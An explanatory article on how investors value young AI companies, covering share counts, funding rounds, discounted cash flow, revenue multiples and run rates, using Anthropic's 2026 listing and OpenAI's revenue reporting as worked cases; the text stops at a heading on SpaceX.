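# How young AI companies are valued when their worth depends on AI's future growth

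## What it means to value a company that has barely begun to earn

Valuing a company means estimating what the business, or a share in it, is worth. For an established business, the estimate can draw on a long record of sales and profits. A young artificial intelligence (AI) company has a short record, often with losses, and most of its worth lies in what it may earn years from now, which depends on how much the world comes to spend on AI. Investors have to agree on a price before they know how much that will be, each time such a company raises money or sells shares to the public.

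### The companies and the money that links them

The companies discussed here do at least one of three things. Model developers, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, train large AI models and sell access to them. Product firms, such as the maker of the coding tool Cursor, build software on top of models, often ones trained by another company. Computing firms, such as CoreWeave and the cloud businesses of Amazon and Microsoft, fill data centres with chips and rent out the computing power. Some companies do more than one. Google, for example, trains its own models and also supplies computing power to Anthropic, a competitor.

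Money enters this system when a customer pays for an AI product. The product firm passes part of it to a model developer, the developer pays for computing, and the computing firm buys chips. In *The AI Trade Deconstructed*, Aswath Damodaran (2026) put yearly revenue from AI products and services at about $250 billion, which he called small beside the sums already invested. Every company in this chain is counting on customers to spend trillions.

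Contracts and shareholdings tie the companies even more closely together. *Anthropic's IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to nearly $900 billion of computing from partners including Amazon and Google. Those partners will collect the money only if Anthropic's sales grow enough to pay it. Several of Anthropic's suppliers also own part of it. When it listed on the stock market, seven technology companies, including Google and the chip designer Nvidia, bought a further $26 billion of its shares (Anthropic, 2026). If Anthropic failed, a supplier that owned shares would lose both a customer and its investment.

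The companies still have competing interests. Rent for a data centre is income to its owner and an expense to the developer using it, so cheaper computing helps the developer and hurts the owner. For reasons like this, Damodaran expects the companies' fortunes to diverge more from now on. But a shortfall in total AI spending would hurt nearly all of them.

### What a share is a claim on

A share is a claim on whatever remains after a company has paid everyone it owes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, explains in its *Investor Bulletin* on bankruptcy that bondholders, suppliers and employees are all paid before ordinary shareholders, who usually end up with nothing. In return for this risk, shareholders keep everything above the fixed sums the company owes to others.

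According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, Class A and Class N shares have the same claim on the company's money, but Class N shares ordinarily carry no vote. The founders, through a company of their own, hold a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters but no claim on money. Valuation deals with the claim on money, so the Class F share does not affect the calculations below.

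The value of the shares also differs from the value of the business, meaning the operation that makes and sells things. The shares are worth the value of the business plus the company's cash, minus its debt. If the business is worth $10 billion and the company holds $2 billion in cash and owes $3 billion, the shares are worth $9 billion in total. The adjustment can be large for an AI company that has just raised money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted $131 billion on hand at Anthropic before the listing brought in more. An analyst who compares the full value of the shares with revenue is counting that money as part of the value of the AI business.

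### How a funding round or a listing sets a price

A private company sells new shares in a funding round, at a price it negotiates with a small number of investors. Newspapers then report a "post-money" valuation, which *What Makes a Peer?* (2026) defines as the price per share in the latest round multiplied by the total number of shares, including those set aside for employees' options. The "pre-money" valuation leaves out the cash raised in the round. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026) reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion from investors at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, which made its post-money valuation $852 billion.

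Headline valuations can also mislead because they apply the price of the newest shares to every share in the company. Investors in a late round usually receive preferred shares, which may entitle them to their money back before ordinary shareholders get anything. *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2020) valued each class of share separately at 135 American private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. The reported valuations averaged 48% more than the paper's estimates. The payments firm Square, which was part of the research, is only one case, but it shows how far a headline valuation can be from what public investors will pay. Private investors had valued Square at $6 billion, the researchers' model gave $2.2 billion, and the company went public at $2.66 billion (Stanford GSB, 2017).

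In a stock market listing, or initial public offering (IPO), banks ask large investors how many shares they would buy and at what price. The company and the banks then agree on an offer price. The SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin* explains that a high price raises more money for the company and larger fees for the banks, while a low price pleases the banks' clients, who are the first buyers. The offer price is a negotiated estimate, and shares can trade at a very different price within hours. Anthropic's shares were offered at $83 and closed their first day at $97.17, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

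### One company, two market values

Even when a company's shares have a price, their total worth depends on which shares one counts. For example, a hypothetical company might have 80 million shares trading at $10, and employees who hold options to buy 20 million new shares at $1 each.

- The basic value counts the shares that exist: 80 million × $10 = $800 million.
- The fully diluted value also counts the shares that the options would create: 100 million × $10 = $1 billion.

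Subtracting the $20 million that employees would pay to exercise their options gives a stricter figure of $980 million. A buyer of the whole company would have to pay the option holders too, so the fully diluted figure is closer to the real cost.

Singh, in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?*, calculates from the prospectus that at $78 a share, the top of the range first proposed, Anthropic's basic value was $1.02 trillion, based on about 13.09 billion shares. Its fully diluted value, which also counts securities that can turn into shares, was as much as $1.4 trillion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) reports that employees held options on 1.77 billion shares, at an average purchase price of $2.91, and 1.03 billion restricted stock units, which are shares promised to staff who stay long enough. At $78 a share, these come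 to about $218 billion, a little over half of the difference between the two values. Other securities that can turn into shares make up the rest. Anthropic's ratio of value to revenue can therefore be more than a third higher when calculated from the fully diluted value instead of the basic one.

### Discounting future cash

None of this arithmetic tests whether $78 or $83 is a sensible price. For that an analyst needs an estimate that does not start from what buyers are paying, and the standard one is the discounted cash flow (DCF). It adds up the cash that a business should produce in each future year, after reducing each amount for delay and risk:

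Value = CF₁ / (1 + r) + CF₂ / (1 + r)² + … + CFₙ / (1 + r)ⁿ

CF₁ is the expected cash flow in the first year. Cash flow is what the business has left after paying for running costs, taxes and investments, and the expected figure is the average over good and bad outcomes, weighted by their probability. The rate r is the cost of capital, the yearly return investors require for taking the risk. At 12%, a dollar due in a year is worth 1/1.12, or about 89 cents, today.

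Suppose a young company will spend $100 million more than it takes in next year, earn a little the year after, and do well in the third.

| Year | Cash flow | Divide by | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$100 million | 1.120 | −$89 million |
| 2 | $20 million | 1.254 | $16 million |
| 3 | $150 million | 1.405 | $107 million |
| Total | | | about $33 million |

Nobody would sell the company for $33 million, because it will not close after three years. The terminal value stands for all the cash that comes later. If cash flow grows at a steady rate g for ever after year n, the endless sum shrinks to a short formula:

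Terminal value = CFₙ × (1 + g) / (r − g)

With growth of 4% a year, the cash flows after year three are worth $150 million × 1.04 / (0.12 − 0.04), or $1.95 billion, at the end of that year. Discounted to today, they are worth $1.39 billion, and the whole business is worth about $1.42 billion. Nearly 98% of that value therefore comes from after the three-year forecast. The formula works only if g is less than r, and g also should not exceed the economy's growth rate, or the company would eventually become larger than the economy.

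Analysts often prefer to focus on the next year or two, where they feel surer of their numbers. Damodaran (2013) objected that the "end game" determines the value of young companies. In *The Dark Side of Valuation*, he also writes that an asset can have value only if its expected cash flows turn positive at some time. A company losing money today can still meet that condition, but all of its value must then come from later years, where the evidence is thinnest.

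The cost of capital matters more for the same reason. Raising it from 12% to 15% in the example lowers the value from $1.42 billion to $0.96 billion, with no change in the forecast. For a company with little debt, the rate is roughly the yield on safe government bonds plus a premium for risk; a 4% yield and an 8-point premium would give the 12% above. If the company also relies on debt, its cost of capital is an average of the returns shareholders and lenders require, weighted by how much each has put in. In standard theory, investors earn a premium only for risk they cannot remove by diversifying. Owning a model developer, a product firm and a data centre company removes less risk than owning three unrelated companies, since weak demand for AI would hurt all three.

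### Value and price

In his course notes, Damodaran (2026), who teaches finance at New York University, distinguishes between "value" and "price", words often used interchangeably. Value is an estimate based on an asset's cash flows, growth and risk. Price is what buyers pay, and analysts price a company by looking at what others are paying for similar ones. In his slides, he attributes price to market mood, momentum and "surface stories" about the business.

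A calculation can look like valuing and still be pricing. Damodaran (2023), in *Price and value*, describes a software company with $2 million of revenue and a loss of $1 million. A venture capitalist forecasts earnings of $10 million in year three, assumes a sale at 20 times earnings, and discounts the resulting $200 million at 50% a year to get $59 million today. Damodaran puts the word "valuation" in quotation marks here. The method does discount a future amount, but that amount depends on the multiple of 20, which is a guess about what buyers will be paying in three years.

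Value and price can differ widely. In June 2026 shares of SpaceX, the rocket company that also owns the AI developer xAI, traded at about $2.7 trillion in total, while Damodaran estimated that the company was worth $1.3 trillion. In the interview that excessreturnspod published as *Full Transcript*, he called SpaceX "a great company, but at the wrong price", and allowed that someone with a different story about the future could value it at $2 trillion. A DCF is no more certain than its forecasts, but it lets a critic find the assumption behind the number and argue with it.

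### Two companies with the same revenue

Two invented companies each had $1 billion of revenue in the past year. One of them, Steady, grows 5% a year and keeps 20% of its revenue as cash. Because its growth is constant, the terminal value formula applies at once. If investors require a 10% annual return, the formula gives a value of $4.2 billion.

Doubler grows 100% a year and for now spends more than it earns. Once the doubling stops, it too will grow 5% a year and keep 20% of its revenue. Investors require a 15% annual return throughout because the risk is greater. Doubler's value depends on how long the doubling lasts and how much it costs.

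| Company | Years of doubling | Yearly cash shortfall while doubling | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | none | none | $4.2 billion |
| Doubler | 5 | $1 billion | $30 billion |
| Doubler | 1 | $1 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Doubler | 5 | $10 billion | about zero |

Present revenue is the same in every row, so it cannot be used to rank the companies, and the growth rate alone is not enough either. If Doubler's growth lasts five years and requires little spending, the company is worth seven times as much as Steady, but if the growth lasts only one year, Steady is worth more. In the last row, Doubler still reaches $32 billion of revenue, but the spending needed to get there cancels out everything it later earns. Damodaran warned in the same interview that AI growth can destroy value if it needs huge investment and brings in thin margins.

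## Pricing on present revenue: multiples and run rates

In the last example, Steady was worth 4.2 times its yearly revenue and Doubler as much as 30 times. Analysts call this ratio the revenue multiple. To price a company, they multiply its revenue by the multiple at which similar companies trade. They don't have to make their own forecast, which is much of the appeal when a company is young and losing money. But every multiple implies a forecast, which can be worked out with a little algebra.

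### The forecast inside a multiple

Suppose a company has revenue R, which grows at a steady rate g, and keeps a share m of its revenue as cash. Next year's cash flow will be R × (1 + g) × m. As in the terminal value formula, dividing that by r − g gives the value of the business, where r is the cost of capital. Dividing again by R gives the multiple:

Value / R = m × (1 + g) / (r − g)

For Steady, this comes to 0.2 × 1.05 / (0.10 − 0.05), or 4.2.

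A young company needs one more term. Suppose its revenue first grows at a faster rate h for n years, while it breaks even, and only then settles down to grow at g and earn the margin m. Each fast year multiplies the revenue by 1 + h, and each year of waiting divides the value by 1 + r:

Value / R = [(1 + h) / (1 + r)]ⁿ × m × (1 + g) / (r − g)

Doubler grows 100% a year for five years, and its investors require a 15% annual return. The bracketed term is 2 / 1.15, or 1.74, and its fifth power is 15.9. The rest of the formula comes to 2.1, so the multiple is about 33. The multiple was 30 in the earlier example because Doubler also lost $1 billion in each of those years. Small changes to the assumptions change the multiple a lot.

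| Assumptions for Doubler | Revenue multiple |
|---|---|
| Five years of doubling, 20% margin, 15% return | 33 |
| Required return of 18% | 23 |
| Margin of 10% | 17 |
| Three years of doubling | 11 |
| Three years of doubling and a margin of 10% | 5.5 |

Different forecasts can also produce the same multiple. Doubler would trade at 11 times revenue if buyers expected three years of doubling and a 20% margin, or five years of doubling and a 6.6% margin. The multiple alone doesn't show which forecast buyers are using. An analyst who applies another company's multiple also adopts the assumptions about growth, margin and risk behind it, usually without checking whether they fit the company being valued.

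### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic's accounts show how much work this can take with a real company. They became public in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement it filed on 26 October, and in an amendment a week later. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, up 1,300% from about $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). The amendment added the third quarter, which *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) compares with the second. The first-quarter figures below are the totals minus the later quarters.

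| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the quarter before | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | about $4.7 billion | | about −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% | $974 million |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% | −$567 million |

Growth of 47% in three months is still extraordinary, but it is a third of the previous quarter's rate. Lower prices on new models and contractual discounts account for a little of the slowdown. Nolan reports that they reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Without them, growth would have been about 52%.

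The return to a loss had two main causes. Anthropic spent $5 billion on computing power under short-term contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), which it told investors costs much more than capacity under its multi-year deals. It also recorded $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Anthropic's own "adjusted" operating margin, which excludes those charges and the shares it pays to staff, fell from 19% to 15%. Investors should be wary of excluding share-based pay, since paying staff in shares reduces every other shareholder's stake in the company.

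The net loss for the quarter was far larger, at $23.3 billion, more than the company's revenue. Most of it came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lenders can exchange for shares. When investors value Anthropic more highly, the amount it owes these lenders rises too, and it must record the increase as a loss even though it spends no cash.

### One price, many multiples

Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reported that the offer price of $83 a share valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) adds, citing CNBC, that this is the fully diluted value. The basic value was about $1.1 trillion. Either value can be the numerator of a revenue multiple, and at least five figures could be the denominator.

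| Revenue used | Amount | Multiple of fully diluted value | Multiple of basic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year 2025 | $4.6 billion | 326 | 239 |
| Twelve months to September 2026 | $35.3 billion | 42 | 31 |
| One month × 12, as reported before the filing | $65 billion | 23 | 17 |
| Third quarter of 2026 × 4 | $68 billion | 22 | 16 |
| September 2026 × 12, estimated | $77 billion | 19 | 14 |

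*Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, gives revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. The figure for the twelve months to September adds an estimated $2 billion for the last quarter of 2025. The last row assumes that sales grew at an even pace from month to month, which would put September's revenue at about $6.4 billion. Subtracting the $131 billion that Anthropic held before the listing would price the AI business alone and lower every multiple by roughly a tenth.

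A newspaper could therefore correctly describe the same shares, on the same day, as costing 14 times revenue or 326 times, so a multiple is almost meaningless for a company growing this fast unless the revenue figure is quoted with it. The 2025 revenue figure is out of date, since Anthropic now sells more than that in a month. But even among the multiples based on revenue that includes 2026, the highest is three times the lowest.

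The weeks before Anthropic's listing also show how the multiple depends on growth. When the company filed its first registration statement, the price under discussion was about $2 trillion, or 43 times annualised second-quarter revenue. Armstrong (2026) tests that price in *Is Anthropic Worth $2 Trillion?*. A week later, the amendment raised the latest quarterly revenue by 47%. At the same multiple, the company would have been worth $2.9 trillion, but 吕 reports that some investors were now considering about $1.5 trillion, which lowered the multiple to 22. Slower growth is one likely reason, but it doesn't explain the whole drop, because technology shares were also falling and borrowing for AI data centres had become more expensive.

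### From one month to a whole year

Three of the five revenue figures in the table are run rates, meaning revenue from a short recent period scaled up to a year. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* converts one back to monthly revenue. A run rate of $65 billion means that Anthropic took in about $5.4 billion in a month, up from $3.9 billion when the figure was $47 billion. Last year's sales are a poor guide to the value of a business that has since grown tenfold, while a run rate at least reflects its present size. If growth continues, actual revenue will exceed the run rate. Anthropic's first-half revenue, doubled, came to $32.6 billion, and the company passed that total before the end of September.

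Multiplying a month's revenue by twelve assumes that the month will repeat. Investors took the habit from subscription software, where customers sign up for a year at a fixed fee and ARR stands for "annual recurring revenue". For AI companies, ARR often means only "annualised run rate", which can include revenue that may not recur.

Most of Anthropic's revenue is not guaranteed to continue. Kahn reports that about $13.1 billion of its first-half revenue, or 80%, came from business customers who pay according to how much they use, and that many of their contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of business that Anthropic had not yet delivered, which was less than the company had sold in the previous three months. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum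 spend. These contracts make its revenue more secure, but Anthropic must provide more computing for each dollar it earns from them.

Usage-based contracts can also help the seller. Morningstar's *Which of the 3 giant AI IPOs should you buy?* points out that one successful product launch can multiply a customer's spending without any sales effort. It puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 140%, meaning customers from a year ago, including those who have since left, now spend about 40% more in total. This is strong evidence that customers find the product useful, but it comes from a period when companies everywhere were trying out AI. The same contracts would let them cut spending just as quickly.

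Calculating a run rate from one month's revenue multiplies any one-off sale by twelve. Suppose a small AI company normally sells $10 million a month, and in December a customer pays another $6 million to have its old software rewritten, a one-time job. The December run rate is $192 million instead of $120 million. At 20 times revenue, that sale adds $1.44 billion to the company's price. With usage-based billing, an outsider may not be able to spot this, because the bill for a one-time project looks the same as the bill for daily work.

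A run rate can also depend on very few customers. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), a Chinese article that cites Reuters, reports that two customers each supplied 12% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, or about $550 million apiece. The prospectus does not name them, but some investors have guessed that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two coding tools that offer Anthropic's models alongside those of its competitors. If they are right, these customers could send their users' work to another developer without rebuilding their products. Anthropic's revenue has grown so much since 2025 that the two may now matter less, but an analyst would still want to know which customers a run rate depends on before multiplying it by 20.

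### Sales through a partner

Two companies may count revenue differently even when they measure the same month. Model developers sell partly through cloud providers, which handle the customer and keep a share of the payment. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) explains the two ways to record such a sale. If a customer pays $100 through a cloud provider, Anthropic reports gross revenue, counting the full $100 and listing the provider's share as an expense. For certain partner sales, OpenAI reports net revenue, which includes only its own share. US accounting rules allow both methods, depending on which company controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the service.

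The choice has no effect on profit. Suppose the provider keeps $20 of the $100 and the developer spends $60 on everything else.

| | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Provider's share, as an expense | $20 | none |
| Other costs | $60 | $60 |
| Profit | $20 | $20 |
| Profit margin | 20% | 25% |

Gross accounting raises revenue R and lowers the multiple m by the same factor, so the value of the business does not change. A company that reports gross revenue should therefore trade at a lower multiple than an identical company that reports net revenue. An analyst who applies the same multiple to both will overprice the first or underprice the second.

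In autumn 2026 this difference came to $20 billion a year at OpenAI. News outlets reported in September that its annualised revenue had reached $70 billion. In early October The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) reported that it was $20 billion lower, and Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*, citing the Financial Times, put it at close to $50 billion at the end of September. Mills's sources said the higher figure came from an attempt to "gross up" revenue, because investors wanted a number they could compare with Anthropic's. OpenAI had not lost any customers between the two reports. It had itself complained about such numbers before. Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* describes an internal memo, obtained by The Verge, in which OpenAI accused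 Anthropic of overstating its revenue.

The revision changes which company looks cheaper. In November, 吕 reports, OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. That is 25 times its net revenue of $50 billion, compared with Anthropic's multiple of 22. OpenAI's multiple falls to 18 on its gross revenue of $70 billion, which is calculated by a method closer to Anthropic's. The gross comparison is fairer, but it relies on a figure that OpenAI prepared for investors and that outsiders cannot reproduce.

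### Why investors keep using multiples

Defenders of multiples can point out that a company has already received or billed its revenue, while a DCF for a young company consists almost entirely of guesses about later years. Revenue also leaves managers less room for judgement than profit does. For the third quarter, Anthropic's result was a loss of $23.3 billion, a loss of $567 million or an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion, depending on which costs one includes. Its revenue was $17.0 billion in all three cases. A price-to-earnings ratio would have been impossible to calculate from either loss, and one based on the adjusted profit would have favoured the company.

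This defence works better for a listed company's audited revenue than for a run rate. A private company can choose which month to annualise, decide what revenue counts as recurring and pass the result to reporters without publishing the calculation. The OpenAI revision shows how much such a figure can change. Mills expects investors in public markets to prefer actual revenue for this reason.

Multiples are also useful for following one company over time. PitchBook's *Ranking the AI Giants* (2026) calculated early in the year that Anthropic traded at 27.1 times its run rate, based on a valuation of $380 billion and annualised revenue of $14 billion. By the listing, its value had roughly quadrupled and its run rate had grown about fivefold, so the multiple had fallen to around 20. This suggests that buyers were paying somewhat less for each dollar of sales than in the winter, and the higher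 valuation need not mean that they had become much more excited. The multiple doesn't show whether they were paying too much both times.

Comparing the multiples of different companies is harder. In *Anthropic grew from $1B to $30B in 15 months*, the venture capitalist Tunguz asked why Anthropic, then still private, had a lower multiple than comparable listed companies that were growing far more slowly. He used expected revenue for the next twelve months, which for Anthropic relied on his own estimate of an $80 billion run rate. At the $380 billion valuation from early 2026, revenue of $30 billion gives a multiple of 13 and $80 billion gives less than 5, so some of the discount may come from his estimate.

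Tunguz thought the discount was rational, and his reasons correspond closely to the terms in the formula. Buyers did not know whether Anthropic would earn the high margins of a software business or become a "capital-intensive utility", which affects m. They also did not know whether the surge in sales that March and April would continue, which affects h and n. New rules on AI could upset any of the forecasts. The accounts published since then have not settled whether Anthropic's margins will be high. Kahn puts the cost of serving customers in the first half at $2.4 billion, only 15% of revenue, a share that resembles a software company's. But 吕 reports that all computing and infrastructure, including developing new models, took 57% of revenue over nine months. Whether Anthropic resembles a software company depends largely on whether it can ever stop spending so much on new models.

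Some analysts try to correct for growth by dividing the multiple by the growth rate. Morningstar does this for Databricks, a data software company that had a valuation of $134 billion and a run rate of $5.4 billion, growing 65% a year. Its multiple of 25, divided by 65, gives 0.38. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 1,100% higher than a year before, so its multiple of 22 gives 0.02. By this measure Anthropic appears to be nineteen times cheaper than Databricks, which is hard to believe. The ratio treats growth as though it would last equally long at both companies, and Anthropic's was already slowing. Even if Anthropic's revenue kept growing 47% every quarter, its yearly growth would fall to about 370%, and the ratio would triple without any change in the price.

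### Revenue without costs

The economist Dean Baker objects to valuing companies on multiples of revenue. In *It's the Silly Season on Wall Street*, Baker (2026) mocks an online Financial Times calculator that estimated Anthropic's worth from readers' guesses at its future revenue and a multiple. He supposes that Anthropic has $300 billion in annual revenue and equal costs. At a multiple of 5, near the bottom of the calculator's range, the company would be worth $1.5 trillion while making no profit.

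The algebra supports him. If m is zero forever, the correct multiple is zero, however large the revenue. A multiple of 5 makes sense only if the company will one day earn margins like those of the businesses from which the 5 was taken, and the calculator had no input for that assumption. His example is harsher than Anthropic's present accounts, though. Operating expenses in the third quarter were $17.5 billion, or $70 billion a year at that rate, and revenue almost covered them. Costs of $300 billion assume a later and much larger Anthropic, whose revenue is just as uncertain. Baker's argument shows that a multiple cannot replace an estimate of future margins, but it does not provide that estimate.

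Damodaran had reached a similar view of the listings through a different argument. In October he published a post whose title linked annual run rates with "eyeballs", the visitor counts on which investors priced internet companies in the late 1990s, when many had hardly any revenue. Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, summarises the post's argument that investors would price Anthropic and OpenAI on "buzzy metrics" such as run rates rather than value them. The comparison slightly understates the worth of run rates, because a website visitor may never pay anything, while Anthropic's customers have paid billions. But a run rate, like a visitor count, leaves out the cost of serving users and how long they will stay. Damodaran began estimating both once the prospectus was out.

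## Valuing the trajectory: from a growth story to a number

Damodaran published his valuation of Anthropic on 28 October 2026, two days after the prospectus came out. He thinks revenue could approach $1 trillion a year by 2036, about twenty times its likely level for 2026, and he values the company at $1.48 trillion. In this trajectory-based valuation, he starts from present revenue, forecasts revenue, margins, investment and risk over ten years, and converts the forecast into a value today with a discounted cash flow (DCF) model.

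### The forecasts an analyst needs

A revenue forecast usually has two parts: how much customers will spend in the whole market, and what share of that spending the company will win. In the June interview with excessreturnspod, Damodaran was willing to assume that the AI market would grow to $5 trillion or $6 trillion. Anthropic would need 17% to 20% of that market to reach $1 trillion in annual revenue, or a third of a $3 trillion market. AI products and services now bring in about $250 billion a year, a quarter of what he expects Anthropic alone to sell. Anthropic's own $30 trillion figure, described in Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth $30 trillion* (2026), is a total addressable market, meaning the revenue it would earn if it captured every possible sale.

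The analyst also has to estimate what share of revenue will eventually remain as operating profit, before interest and tax. 金融界's *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026), a Chinese press report on the valuation, gives Damodaran's figure as 27.5%. The prospectus offers some support for a healthy margin, because Anthropic's computing costs have fallen from more than 250% of quarterly revenue to 48%. But sales were growing so fast in those quarters that the figures are a weak guide to where that share will settle.

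A forecast is inconsistent if it gives one company the customers of a mass market and the margins of a premium market. In his August slides, *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026), Damodaran expects AI to split into a mass market for cheap, standard products and a premium market for powerful ones. Premium sellers can charge more and keep customers longer, but each improvement in their products uses more computing. Mass-market sellers charge less and benefit sooner from falling costs.

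Growth also requires investment, which analysts often summarise in a sales-to-capital ratio, the extra yearly revenue that each dollar of new investment brings. Damodaran uses 3, so Anthropic would have to invest about $317 billion to add $950 billion of yearly revenue. Anthropic rents much of its computing, and rent is a running cost that reduces the margin, which helps explain why this investment is much smaller than its roughly $900 billion of computing commitments. An analyst who also treated the rent as investment would count the same computing twice. A company that buys its own data centres should have a higher margin and a lower sales-to-capital ratio than one that rents.

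Damodaran sets the cost of capital at 9.74%. Anthropic argues that businesses will find it hard to drop its Claude models once they depend on them, which would make its revenue safer. Damodaran responds that this hasn't been tested in a recession, when companies might cut AI spending. Five customers supply a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, and he gives its bond rating as BB+, a notch below investment grade. But the company has a lot of cash and can now raise more on the stock market. The cost of capital covers only part of the risk to shareholders, so analysts often account separately for the failure probability, the chance that the shares end up worth little or nothing.

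### Rebuilding the $1.48 trillion

A much simplified version of the valuation fits on one page. It uses Damodaran's 2036 revenue of $1 trillion, his margin, his sales-to-capital ratio and his cost of capital. The remaining assumptions are additions of this reconstruction:

- Anthropic's revenue for 2026 is $50 billion, which is what it will be if the fourth quarter merely matches the third.
- Revenue then rises by the same amount, $95 billion, every year until 2036.
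- The operating margin rises in equal steps, from 2.75% in 2027 to 27.5% in 2036.
- The company pays 25% tax on its operating profit and gets no relief for past losses.
- After 2036 revenue grows 3.5% a year for ever, with no change in the margin, the sales-to-capital ratio or the cost of capital.
- Each year's cash arrives at the end of the year, and the calculation leaves out the cash and debt that Anthropic has now.

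The cash flow for each year is then:

Cash flow = revenue × margin × (1 − tax rate) − increase in revenue / 3

For 2036 this gives $206 billion of profit after tax ($1,000 billion × 0.275 × 0.75), minus $32 billion of new investment. The table shows rounded amounts for four of the ten years, in billions of dollars.

| Year | Revenue | Profit after tax | New investment | Cash flow | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
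| 2027 | 145 | 3 | 32 | −29 | −26 |
| 2030 | 430 | 35 | 32 | 4 | 3 |
| 2033 | 715 | 103 | 32 | 72 | 37 |
| 2036 | 1,000 | 206 | 32 | 175 | 69 |

The cash flows from all ten years are worth $204 billion today. The terminal value is the 2037 cash flow of $202 billion divided by 0.0974 − 0.035, or $3.23 trillion at the end of 2036. Discounting that over ten years at 9.74% means dividing it by 2.53, which gives $1.28 trillion today. The total is $1.48 trillion, of which 86% comes from the years after 2036.

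The reconstruction assumes 3.5% growth after 2036 in order to match Damodaran's figure. Growth of 4% would have given $1.59 trillion. Many other combinations of inputs would also match his figure, so the match is not evidence that he used these inputs. The reconstruction is useful for testing how much the valuation changes when one input changes.

### Changing one input

Damodaran also gave a worst case of $200 billion and a best case of $1.5 trillion for 2036 revenue. The next table shows the result of the calculation with each of them, and then with other changes to the central case. Only the input named in each row changes.

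| Input changed | Value today |
|---|---|
| None (central case) | $1.48 trillion |
| Revenue of $200 billion in 2036 | $0.31 trillion |
| Revenue of $1.5 trillion in 2036 | $2.21 trillion |
| Operating margin of 20% | $1.00 trillion |
| Cost of capital of 12% | $0.93 trillion |
| $1.50 of sales per dollar invested | $1.21 trillion |
| Growth of 3% after 2036 | $1.39 trillion |

The high revenue case is worth seven times the low one. No other row has nearly as wide a range, although a lower margin or a higher cost of capital would still remove a third of the value. In this model, the value rises almost in proportion to 2036 revenue, by about $146 billion for every extra $100 billion of revenue. An analyst who wants a better estimate should therefore spend most of the effort on forecasting Anthropic's sales and the profit on them.

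The inputs would probably move together. If sales fell short because rivals offered equally good models, prices would fall too, which would lower the margin. With revenue of $200 billion and a margin of 10%, Anthropic would be worth only about $0.1 trillion.

Even the $0.31 trillion for the low case is probably too high, because Anthropic has already ordered so much computing. About $452 billion of its commitments fall due by the end of 2030, according to the November prospectus figure cited in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (Phalippou, 2026). In the low case, revenue from 2027 to 2030 totals only $350 billion. Anthropic's sales would not cover what it owed suppliers, even before it paid its staff, so it would have to use up its cash, renegotiate the contracts or find new investors. In the central case, revenue over those four years is $1.15 trillion and the commitments look manageable.

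### From the company to one share

To compare a company's valuation with its share price, an investor has to divide the valuation by the number of shares. Suppose Damodaran's $1.48 trillion is the value of all the equity. The basic count of 13.09 billion shares gives $113 a share, while the fully diluted count of about 18 billion gives $82. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, the shares would have looked like a bargain on the basic count but fairly priced on the fully diluted one.

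Selling new shares in later years will also reduce each present holder's stake, which is called dilution. Whether dilution costs the holders anything depends on the price of the new shares. If a company has 100 million shares and its forecast cash flows, including a shortfall of $500 million next year, are worth $2 billion today, each share is worth $20.

| Price of the new shares | New shares sold | Value of company with the new cash | Value per share |
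|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 25 million | $2.5 billion | $20.00 |
| $10 | 50 million | $2.5 billion | $16.67 |

If investors pay the full $20, the old shareholders own a smaller part of a richer company and lose nothing. If investors have turned pessimistic and the company must accept $10, the old shareholders' stake loses a sixth of its value. An analyst who has already subtracted the $500 million shortfall from the cash flows should not also deduct for the new shares, except for the loss from selling them below their value. Leaving out both the shortfall and the new shares would ignore the funding the company needs to grow.

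In the reconstruction of Anthropic, the shortfalls from 2027 to 2029 total $61 billion, which the $131 billion the company held before the listing would cover. In the high-revenue case they total $97 billion, because faster growth requires more investment before the profits arrive. So in either case Anthropic could avoid selling shares at a bad price, provided the margin improves on schedule.

Dilution from paying staff in shares is harder to see. If a company gives its staff new shares equal to 2% of the total every year, a holder's stake shrinks by 18% in ten years. The forecast can include this pay as a wage cost in the margin or as a growing number of shares. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin excludes share-based pay, so an analyst who projects that margin and divides by today's share count will overstate the value of each share.

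### SpaceX, one business at a time

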